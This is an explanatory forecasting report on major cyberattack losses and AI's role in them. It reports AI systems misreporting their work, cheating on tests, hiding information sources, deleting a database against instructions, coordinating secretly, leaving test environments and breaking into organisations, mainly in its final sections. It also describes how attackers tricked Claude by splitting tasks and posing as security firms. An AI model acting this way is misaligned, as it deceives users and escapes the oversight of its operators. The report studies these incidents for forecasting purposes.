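If a forecaster knows how quickly attacks become rarer as losses grow, the rate at one loss threshold can help estimate the rate at another. In a power law, the number of attacks with losses above x falls as x^(−α), so raising the threshold tenfold divides the number by 10^α. If ten attacks a year cost more than $100 million, one a year costs more than $1 billion when α is 1, and two do when α is 0.7. A smaller α means a heavier tail, so a few attacks account for more of the total loss. NotPetya alone makes up about 43% of the losses in the table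 above.

The best available check in money terms is Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), a study of roughly 100 of the largest cyber incidents over five years. The median loss was $47 million, just over a quarter of the incidents cost more than $100 million, and five cost at least $1 billion. About five times as many incidents therefore passed $100 million as passed $1 billion, which implies an α of about 0.7. With only five incidents above $1 billion, one more or one fewer would change α noticeably. Five in five years is also somewhat more than the 0.7 a year in the list of attacks, though the study may include incidents that were not attacks.

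If α is between 0.7 and 1, the rate of 0.7 a year above $1 billion implies these rates at other thresholds:

| Loss above | Attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.5 to 7 | 97% or more |
| $1 billion | 0.7 | 50% |
| $10 billion | 0.07 to 0.14 | 7% to 13% |

A question about an attack above $100 million is of little use without further conditions, because the answer is almost certain to be Yes. The top row is also consistent with Cyentia Institute's data, which suggest about five incidents a year above $100 million.

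When α is 1 or less, a pure power law has no finite average. In practice, the average loss in a record never stabilizes, because an event large enough to shift it eventually occurs. An insurer who based prices on the average loss from the quiet years between 2018 and 2023 would have set them far too low for 2024.

Researchers disagree about whether cyber losses follow a power law. Most of the dispute concerns data breaches, whose size they measure by the number of personal records exposed. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a power law with an exponent α of about 0.7 in breaches from 2000 to 2008. The exponent was the same across types and sizes of organisation. They concluded that total losses of personal data would grow faster than the number of breaches, because a longer period is more likely to include an enormous breach.

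Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest examined ten years of American breaches in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2015). They found that breach sizes fitted a log-normal distribution well, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, and that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches increased over the decade. They thought the huge breaches that had alarmed the public came from a stable but heavy-tailed process, which occasionally produces very large events.

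A power law and a log-normal distribution can look almost identical over the range where there are data. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line, while the tail of a log-normal distribution bends gently downwards. Suppose there are five attacks a year above $100 million and 0.7 above $1 billion. A power law fits these two rates, and so does a log-normal distribution with a median loss of $1 million. The power law predicts an attack above $10 billion about every 10 years and one above $100 billion about every 73 years. The log-normal predicts them about every 19 and 450 years.

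The dispute makes little difference to the chance of a $1 billion attack next year, because a forecaster can count past attacks of that size. It matters a great deal for a threshold such as the $100 billion in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, because no recorded attack has come close to that amount.

*The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) fitted a power law with an upper limit to the sizes of personal data breaches. It found that the tail had become heavier, with α falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. It estimated the largest possible breach at about 200 million records and projected that this limit would grow by half in five years. By the end of 2016, Yahoo had disclosed one breach of 500 million accounts and another of a billion, both above even the projected limit. An upper limit makes the average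 breach size finite, but past breaches are a weak basis for estimating that limit.

An α estimated from leaked records also can't be applied to financial losses. CSIS lists no financial loss for a 2025 leak of more than 4 billion Chinese user records, while the attack on Jaguar Land Rover was expensive because factories stopped. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) uses financial losses instead, and treats everyday and extreme losses as two groups with separate distributions. This keeps thousands of small losses from determining the shape of the tail, but leaves few cases for estimating the distribution of extreme losses.

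The tail could also change as attackers' abilities change. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects, mainly because sophisticated attacks at scale need more experts than attackers have. He expects AI agents to ease that shortage. If he is right, the largest attacks would become more common relative to smaller ones, and an α estimated from past losses would understate their frequency.

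### Why insurers also model attacks that have not happened

An insurer with many customers can usually rely on losses averaging out. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims, or $100 million, and the chance of more than 20 claims is below 1 in 500. Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same program, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone attacks all of them through it. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year with such an attack.

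Real customers fall between these extremes. CSIS reports that in 2025 attackers used access tokens stolen from the sales software Salesloft and Drift to take data from hundreds of companies. Insurers call the build-up of such linked losses accumulation. Past losses are a poor guide to accumulation because the software that firms share changes every few years and the worst combination may not have occurred yet.

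Insurers therefore also use scenario models. The modeller identifies the software and cloud services that the insured firms have in common, then imagines an attack on one of them and estimates how many firms it would reach and how much each would lose. For example, if 20% of 10,000 insured firms use a program, an attack harms 30% of those users, and each victim loses $5 million, the total loss is $3 billion. The modeller gives each scenario a yearly probability and simulates many thousands of years to estimate figures such as the loss that the insurer should expect to exceed once in 200 years.

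Only some of these inputs come from data. Insurers can survey their customers' software, although customers may not know what their suppliers use. The share of users harmed depends on how fast firms install patches and whether the attack spreads by itself. If quick patching cuts that share from 30% to 10%, the $3 billion loss falls to $1 billion. The probability of the attack is usually the weakest input, since it rests on a few past cases and expert judgement. Modellers also commonly assume a fixed length of disruption and a smooth recovery, as the Cyber Monitoring Centre did for Jaguar Land Rover.

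One published example is *Bashe attack* (2019), which the insurance market Lloyd's produced with the University of Cambridge and others. In its scenario, ransomware spreads by email to more than 600,000 businesses worldwide and costs between $85 billion and $193 billion. Governments run similar exercises. *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) describes official warnings about catastrophic attacks on Britain. Ciaran Martin, founder of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Computer Weekly that an attack by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has been gaining footholds in advance, would be a Category 5 event.

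Such scenarios can show an insurer whether it would survive an attack, but not how likely the attack is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* suggests that insurers could limit their exposure to the largest attacks by excluding Category 5 events from policies, or by having such events trigger payments from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

The scenarios can still miss the kind of attack that happens. The Cyber Monitoring Centre contrasts WannaCry, which infected many organisations directly, with the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which hit one company but caused losses at more than 5,000 others, including its suppliers and dealers. A model that linked firms only through shared software would have missed the losses at those other companies.

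## Cyberattacks carried out with AI: the record and its growth

As far as public accounts show, none of the seven attacks that cost more than $1 billion in the ten years to September 2026 depended on AI. Forecasters therefore have almost no cases from which to calculate a rate for major AI-assisted attacks. They usually count smaller attacks in which people used AI, work out how fast these are increasing, and then ask how much of the increase carries over to the largest attacks.

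### A ledger of AI-assisted attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public ledger of cyberattacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. The security writer Daniel Miessler built it in autumn 2026 from reports by AI developers, security companies, governments and the press. On 17 November it had 289 entries, each covering one operation.

| Year | Entries | Entries in which AI did attack work itself | Share |
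|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In 92 entries, AI carried out at least part of the attack itself. It was semi-autonomous in 67 of these and ran the attack on its own in 25. In the other 197 entries, it only assisted a person, for example by writing a phishing email or cloning a voice.

Every entry has a grade for the strength of the evidence. "Confirmed" means the AI's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has direct evidence, such as the model's logs. "Strong" means a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces, such as code comments in a language model's style. "Suspected" covers thin evidence, including an attacker's own boast. There are 146 confirmed entries, 110 strong and 33 suspected.

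The confirmed share of entries was almost the same in 2024 (14 of 27, or 52%) as in 2025 and 2026 together (51%), so the growth doesn't seem to come from entries with weaker evidence.

But the grades cover only whether attackers used AI, so a confirmed entry may describe a minor or failed attack. All five entries for 2023 involve cloned voices or faked faces, and one is a fake kidnapping call. At least four of the 2024 entries are failed attempts to impersonate a chief executive, including the chief executives of Ferrari and the security company Wiz. A forecaster with a question about attacks on ports or hospitals would have to discard most of the early entries.

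Outsiders can check few of the cases. Of the 289 entries, 201 have only one independent publisher, 31 are known only through an incident database, and 57 have two or more publishers. A few companies' decisions about what to publish can therefore change a year's count considerably. For example, five of the 27 entries for 2024 are state-linked hacking groups that OpenAI and Microsoft exposed in one joint disclosure that February.

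### How fast the count is growing

The 177 entries for 2026 cover 321 days. At the same pace, the full year would have about 201, or 2.5 times as many as 2025. The count grew by a factor of 5.4 from 2023 to 2024 and by a factor of three from 2024 to 2025, so growth has slowed in relative terms.

The total combines two kinds of attack that are growing at very different rates. Entries in which AI did attack work are on course for about 90 in 2026, nearly seven times the 13 in 2025. Entries in which AI only assisted a person are on course for about 111, or 1.7 times the 67 in 2025. Forecasts of autonomous and AI-assisted attacks should therefore use different growth rates.

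If the entries were independent, chance alone would give the 2.5-fold increase a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.3. The true interval is wider because entries often come in batches from one publication.

Several things could make the increase look larger than it was. Miessler assembled the ledger within a few weeks, when reports from 2026 were much easier to find than old ones. AI developers now publish regular accounts of misuse, and security companies have a commercial reason to mention AI. New entries also tend to cover recent attacks. Miessler's newsletter of 18 November, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), gave a total of 286 entries, 174 of them for 2026, so all three entries added since then were for that year. If people had become 50% more likely to report an AI-assisted attack, the real increase would be 1.7-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

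Late reports, by contrast, make the count too low. If half of the attacks in the 60 days before 17 November were still unpublished on that date, and attacks were spread evenly over the year, about 18 would be missing. The full-year figure would then be about 222, or 2.8 times that of 2025. The count may also miss attackers who run a model on their own computers, because they leave no logs with its developer. And as AI becomes an ordinary part of hacking, investigators may stop mentioning it, as they have with search engines.

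A growth factor between 1.5 and 3 is a reasonable reading of the ledger for all AI-assisted attacks.

### What an AI developer can see

AI developers can see how attackers use their models in some attacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for how far the model could help with the harm requested, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

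That rise is not a growth rate for attacks, because the researchers studied only those banned accounts that had enough detail to classify. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Attackers' use of Claude also changed little between the two halves of the year. The median account used it for 16 techniques in both, and the frequency of the leading techniques changed by around a tenth. If many accounts score close to the cut-off for medium risk, a modest change in behaviour can push a large share of them over it.

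The study is more informative about how attackers use AI. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Most attackers seem to use AI to prepare attacks that they then carry out themselves, which makes it hard to say whether AI played a material part.

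The best-documented exception is a 2025 espionage campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

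In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence officers, and people approved what to take. The campaign came close to an autonomous attack, although people chose the targets and authorised each escalation.

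Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. If that means three to six, the success rate was 10–20%. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The case shows that an AI agent can break into major organisations in real conditions, but not how much money was lost or how often such attacks happen. Anthropic found it only because the group used Claude.

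The company's later disclosures can't be used to estimate a rate either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop describes several of them, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. But in a statement published by WDBO, Anthropic said that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel. The number of case studies could therefore double in the next report just because Anthropic chose to include more.

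### What victims report

In its annual report on online crime for 2025, the FBI for the first time counted complaints that mention AI. PPC Land reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2% of all complaints to the bureau and 4.3% of all losses.

Most of this was fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million came from investment scams, or 71% of the total. The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low. They probably are, because victims often can't tell that a message or voice came from a model. The figures cover only one year, so they can't show a trend, and they are a poor guide to break-ins at companies.

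IBM, which sells security products, surveys organisations that have had data breaches. According to Nairametrics, more than a quarter of organisations that suffered a malicious attack in its 2026 survey said that AI drove it, up 56% from the year before, which implies a previous share of about 16%. This growth is much slower than in the ledger, but the two are not directly comparable, because IBM's figure is a share of attacks and would stay the same if attacks with and without AI both doubled.

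Deepfake impersonation made up 45% of the AI-driven attacks in the survey, and AI-written phishing and other messages made up another 17%. The remaining AI-driven attacks were roughly a tenth of all malicious attacks. About half of them involved AI-generated malware, which victims may find hard to recognise. AI-driven attacks cost an average of $6.04 million, against $5.03 million for other attacks. This doesn't show that AI made them costlier, because attackers may use AI more often against large companies, where any breach is expensive.

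Nairametrics also cites a survey in which INTERPOL, the international police organisation, found that AI enabled 55% of reported cybercrime in 36 African countries. AI's share of cybercrime is therefore 2%, 25% or 55%, depending on the source. Each source covers different crimes and relies on different people to notice the use of AI. None of these percentages measures the share of major attacks in which AI plays a material part.

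The records are more consistent on how attackers worked before 2026. According to a report by the security company Malwarebytes, quoted in TechCentral.ie (2026), people still carried out most intrusions manually in 2025, but the first confirmed attacks orchestrated by AI also occurred that year.

### The surge of October 2026

Security companies call October 2026 "Black October". Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about it, and most reported large increases, many of them between 30% and 100% (*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, The Business Times, 2026).

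The Israeli company Sygnia reported three times as many attacks as in October 2025. Kroll reported a rise of 72%, LevelBlue of 60% and Booz Allen Hamilton of 27%. At Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam, incidents or critical cases rose by about two-thirds. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Across these ten firms, the median rise was a little over 60%.

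Calls for help rose more steeply at some firms. GuidePoint Security received five times as many calls from regular customers, and Wiz received three times as many requests for investigations. Calls are a less reliable measure than incidents when firms are full, because a victim that one firm turns away will call another and be counted twice. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

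The survey covered breaches of every kind, so it can't show how many involved AI. Experts interviewed by Reuters blamed freely available AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. That is plausible, but one large, unusually active criminal group would have produced the same counts. Public alarm may also have led more companies to look for intruders who had been in their systems for months. On 21 October, for example, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in the programming language PHP.

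A 60% surge in one month does not justify raising a forecast for all of 2027 by 60%. If October was 60% above normal and the other eleven months were normal, the year's total rose by only 5%. But Rapid7 also described a year-long climb in volume, which is better evidence of a trend. Because attacks cluster, the surge should count for more in a forecast for early 2027 than in one for the whole year.

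### AI's part in the Binance theft

On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. This was about four times the Bybit theft of 2025, the previous record. The FBI attributed it to a North Korean hacking unit, and North Korea denied the claim.

The first reports did not implicate AI. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), published the day after the theft, stated that there was no evidence of its use. Binance's preliminary report of 3 November changed that. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

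1. In June an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned about his role and his colleagues.
2. In September the attackers put another employee through a fake recruitment process. His coding assignment contained malware, which gave them access to his work computer.
3. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices.
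4. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious script on Binance's systems, and the script launched the theft.

So an AI tool played some part in the third step. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling". The public accounts don't explain what the tool did. If it was an agent that broke into the two devices on the attackers' instructions, AI carried out an essential part of the attack. But if the attackers only took over the tool's existing access to the devices, it was little different from any other badly secured program.

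The attackers used the AI coding tool in the first step only as bait. Nothing published so far shows that they used AI themselves to write malware or to pose as recruiters. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) reports that 233 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets in four minutes. An ordinary script can do that, so the speed of the theft isn't evidence that the attackers used AI.

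It is therefore still unclear whether AI played a material part. The theft would probably count under a question that accepts any attack credibly reported as "AI-assisted", but probably not under one that requires AI to have done a substantial part of the attackers' work. The size of the loss is not in doubt. Binance said that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, which leaves roughly $3.5 billion.

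Whether the Binance theft counts as an attack in which AI played a material part has a large effect on the base rate. The theft is one of five known attacks since the start of 2024 that each cost more than $1 billion. A Jeffreys prior adds half a case to the attacks with material AI involvement and half a case to those without. The estimated share with AI involvement is then 1.5/6, or 25%, if the theft counts, and 0.5/6, or 8%, if it doesn't. A forecaster can reasonably use a figure between the two until Binance or an outside investigator publishes more.

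### Adjusting an old rate for new tools

To allow for better tools in 2027, a forecaster can scale the past rate by the expected changes in attempts and success rate, as for any other change in causes. A question about major attacks needs a third ratio, for severity:

new rate = past rate × change in attempts × change in success rate × change in the share of successes large enough to count

Tests of AI models give one clue to these ratios. In its announcement of the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic mentioned evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months, a pace that would quadruple them in a year if it continued. But a model that scores four times as well does not produce four times as many attacks, because attackers also need targets, time and a way to turn access into money. The ledger's count grew about 2.5 times in 2026, and some of that growth came from more reporting,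 not more attacks.

Attackers also can't always use the best models. Developers restrict access to some of them, and Guru and colleagues describe safeguards that block requests for help with ransomware or the mass theft of data. The forecast should therefore depend on the best model that attackers can obtain, which may be months behind the best in existence. Attackers can narrow this gap by stealing access to a model that someone else pays for, known as "LLMjacking", and the ledger includes at least three such cases. They can also use open-source programs that turn a language model into a hacking agent. Miessler tracks 154 of these programs and has found 14 of them in real attacks, by 26 different groups.

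Defenders use AI too. According to a consultation by the American National Academies, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, AI is expected to favour attackers in the near term because it reduces the time and expertise an attack requires. In the longer term, continuous automated testing and repair could shift the advantage to defenders. The consultation describes restricted access to advanced models as a way to give defenders more time. It gives no date for the shift, so a forecaster for 2027 should not assume it will have happened by then.

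*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses expert models to estimate the expected yearly damage in nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step the attacker has to complete. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the general method.

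If an attack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success once the one before it has worked, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raises one step's chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 11.7% of the time, an increase of half. If AI raises all five to 70%, the attack succeeds 16.8% of the time, more than double the original rate. AI can improve a step that already works 85% of the time by a factor of 1.18 at most, and the researchers didn't ask their experts about steps at or above that level. Making a step that works 5% of the time fully reliable could multiply the number of successful attacks by up to 20.

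The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated what value each factor would have if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular test task, and repeated this for increasingly hard tasks. They then discussed their reasons and revised their numbers. This took so long that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

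The results suggest that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. More capable AI increased it further. No single factor explained the increase in every scenario, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Narrower ranges lower the average when the baseline includes a few very large losses, so part of the fall may be an artefact. In the one scenario that both groups covered, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more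 useful for finding which step experts disagree about than for forecasting.

A factor from such a model doesn't apply directly to the 2026 rate, because it compares attacks with AI to attacks without it, and the 2026 rate already includes AI's effect. Suppose an expert thinks that AI multiplied the rate of some attack by 1.5 in 2026 and will multiply it by 2.4 in 2027, both relative to a world without AI. The forecast for 2027 is then the 2026 rate times 2.4/1.5, or 1.6, since multiplying by 2.4 would count AI's 2026 effect twice.

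### Why volume and severity may grow at different rates

Rapid7's figures for October are a small example of incidents becoming more frequent but not more severe. If incidents rose by 41% and severe ones stayed level, the severe share fell by 29%, and a forecaster who had multiplied the old rate of severe incidents by 1.41 would have predicted too many.

In the expert models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, better AI greatly increases successful ransomware attacks on small firms but only modestly increases those on large firms. AI lets more people attempt easy attacks, and the easiest victims are small organisations without a security team. Large companies have more layers of defence, so an attacker has more steps to complete. The results for critical infrastructure are less clear. More attackers go after large targets as AI improves, but successful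 attacks still increase more at small ones.

Some parts of an attack also depend on people and don't get faster when the hacking does. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that in October an American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang, which replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait. Thieves also have to launder what they steal before anyone freezes it. If a gang can handle only a few victims at once, an agent that finds ten times as many ways into companies won't produce ten times the losses.

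Severity could also grow faster than volume. An AI agent can work on many targets at once, as GTG-1002's did, so one group could use a single flaw in popular software to carry out hundreds of break-ins within days, which a count of operations would record as one attack. A higher success rate against well-defended targets would have a similar effect, because a few attacks cause so much of the total loss. Binance said it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If that count is complete, about one attempt in 58 succeeded, and it caused the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. If two in 58 succeeded instead, the volume of attacks would barely change, but the expected number of such thefts would double.

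## Deployed models caught deceiving: the record

Before counting cases of deception, a forecaster needs a way to tell deception from error. The only trace of a model's deception may be a false statement, and models also make false statements by mistake. A theft like the one from Binance is easier to identify because money is missing, whatever part AI played in it.

### A test for deceptive behaviour

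A case counts as deceptive behaviour if it meets three conditions:

- Falsehood: the model told its user or operator something false, or hid something they would have wanted to know.
- Contrary information: there is evidence that the model had information showing the statement was false.
- Goal: the falsehood served some end, such as passing off a task as finished, getting round a restriction or calming an angry user.

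*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, describes a March 2026 case in which a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 told a user it had saved some files. The user asked it twice to check, and it confirmed that the files were saved. But the material existed only in the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, and the user lost it when the software condensed that text.

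The statement was false, and it made the task look finished. If the log shows that the agent never ran a command to save anything, the agent had information that contradicted its statement. Without the log, someone could argue that the agent had confused writing text with writing a file.

Ordinary errors, such as a wrong date, usually fail on contrary information, because nothing in the model's context shows the right answer.

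Flattery is harder to classify. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Praise for a bad business plan is false and pleases the user, but there is rarely evidence that the model had separately assessed the plan as bad. Flattery counts as deception only with such evidence, for example if the model's working notes list the plan's flaws and its answer calls the plan excellent.

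When a user orders a deception, such as a phishing email, the user is the deceiver, and the case belongs with criminals' use of AI. A question about deceiving users or operators would also exclude cases where a model deceives another model. For example, Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a Claude coding agent that asked Google's Gemini model to transcribe a video and was refused. The agent then presented the request as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied.

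### Can anyone read intent from outputs?

Some people object that "deception" implies an intention to mislead, which nobody can read from a model's outputs. Many public cases are open to this objection because they rely on the model's own explanation. A coding agent called CofounderGPT wrote to a user that it had made up data "so you'd stop being angry", and another AI system wrote that it had invented a trading strategy's results "to sound authoritative". These explanations are also outputs, and a model that tends to agree with people may give whatever motive an angry user suggests.

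Reasoning traces, the working text that some models produce before they answer, are better evidence because they come before any accusation. Ezell and colleagues mention a test in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also cite a finding that models penalised for such reasoning can learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Traces may also be getting less informative. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

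The usual reply is that people can score a model's conduct without settling what happened inside it. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, scores deception by the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Such steps include lying to users, discouraging them from investigating a falsehood and erasing records. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker similarly counts covert actions, such as strategically leaving out important information. He uses them as a stand-in for coherent long-term scheming, which he thought current models could not do.

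Scoring conduct suits a forecasting question because a panel can compare an agent's report with the log of what it did. The panel still has to judge whether the falsehood served a goal, and a large sample can help by showing a pattern that a single case can't. Agents that are merely careless should sometimes report finished work as unfinished. If nearly all their false reports make them look more successful, the errors serve a goal, whatever the model's inner state.

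This reply will satisfy readers who want to know how far to trust an agent's reports, but it doesn't settle whether models plan against the people who run them, because a habit picked up in training could produce the same false reports.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The table gives examples from public products, internal use and tests. Most of the public-product cases come from Shaffer Shane and colleagues and are dated by the users' posts on X. The last column grades the evidence that the model deceived someone, which can be weak even when the event itself is certain.

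| Date | System | Setting | Conduct | Found by | Evidence of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Replit's coding agent | Public product | Deleted a live database during a code freeze, against repeated instructions | A user | Weak: the deletion itself is disobedience, not deception |
| November 2025 | Gemini | Public product | Used stored personal information, then told the user it had only made a logical inference | A user | Fairly strong: the reported reasoning trace includes a plan to hide the source |
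| January 2026 | Grok | Public product | Told a user for months that edits were in a review queue that did not exist | A user | Moderate: clearly false, but possibly a repeated invention |
| January 2026 | Claude, as a coding agent | Public product | Wrote an approval to publish a website, then attributed it to the user | A user | Moderate: it may have mistaken its own text for the user's |
| February 2026 | Kimi | Public product | Failed to start Claude Opus, then posed as it for seven hours | A user | Moderate: relies partly on a confession |
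| February 2026 | CofounderGPT | Public product | Said a bug was fixed and made up data to match | A user | Moderate: relies partly on a confession |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, as a coding agent | Public product | Confirmed that it had saved files it had not saved | A user | Moderate: no public log |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Replay of internal use | Changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified | OpenAI | Strong: the developer had the full record |
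| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Test | Cheated on software tasks | METR | Strong for cheating, weaker for lying about it |
| July 2026 | OpenAI research model | Test | Hundreds of agents coordinated in secret and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Fairly strong for concealment |
| Disclosed around the start of August 2026 | Claude models | Tests | Left their test environments and breached three organisations | Anthropic | Weak: a break-in is not a false report |
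| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Test by a UK government institute | Ran a hacking campaign against real people | The institute | Strong, but the targets were outsiders |

The evidence is strongest for models the public can't use, because their developers and testers have full logs. A user who posts a screenshot usually shows only the part of the conversation that caused alarm. To establish a cause, according to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident databases seldom have any of these. In most cases involving public products, outsiders can therefore confirm that the model's statement was false but not that the model had information contradicting it.

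R&D World reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model. METR was estimating how long a task the model could complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate about tenfold, to more than 270 hours. METR decided that none of its figures was a robust measure of the model's ability. The cheating rate doesn't measure how often the model deceives, though, because a model may exploit a flaw in a test openly.

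### The agent break-ins of 2026

News coverage often groups the break-ins of summer 2026 with cases of deception. In all of the break-ins, agents went beyond what anyone had authorised. A break-in counts towards a forecast about deployed models caught deceiving only if the agents also deceived the people in charge of them and the model was available to customers or the public.

In the July attack on Hugging Face, around 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together and used a message board they had created. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian news report based on a *Guardian* article, describes this cooperation as secret and says OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour weeks before the attack. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) notes that OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research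 each helped publish detailed reports.

The case arguably involved deception, because secret coordination conceals activity from the operator. The argument is stronger if the agents took steps to hide the board than if nobody happened to be reading it. The case doesn't count as a deployed model caught deceiving, because the model was an unreleased prototype.

Anthropic found three cases of agents leaving their test environments when it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Потеря контроля над ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Profile. These cases show a failure of containment but not necessarily deception, since an agent can leave a test environment without telling its operator anything false. They also occurred in Anthropic's tests rather than in customer use, even where customers could buy the same model.

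The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked real people during a cybersecurity test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a Claude agent in AISI's testing that used social engineering (tricking people, for example with a fake identity). This was certainly deceptive, but the people it tricked were neither users nor operators, and it happened in a test, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also a commercial product. The question "a publicly available model deceives someone" could therefore resolve Yes on this case, while "a model deceives its user in ordinary use" would resolve No.

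AI agents' access to a portal for Medicare, part of the American public health insurance system, raises the same issue. Unauthorised access alone is overreach, and it becomes deception only if an agent also hid or misdescribed what it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, doesn't count as a deployed model because it was never released to the public. Reuters reported that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, but exceeding its scope is again different from lying.

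None of these cases therefore belongs in a strict count of deployed models caught deceiving their users or operators, but they are relevant to a forecast because they show what current models can do when controls fail. They also led METR to call for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that these would establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. If developers agree to such investigations, there may be better evidence about later cases.

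### Counting the reports that users post

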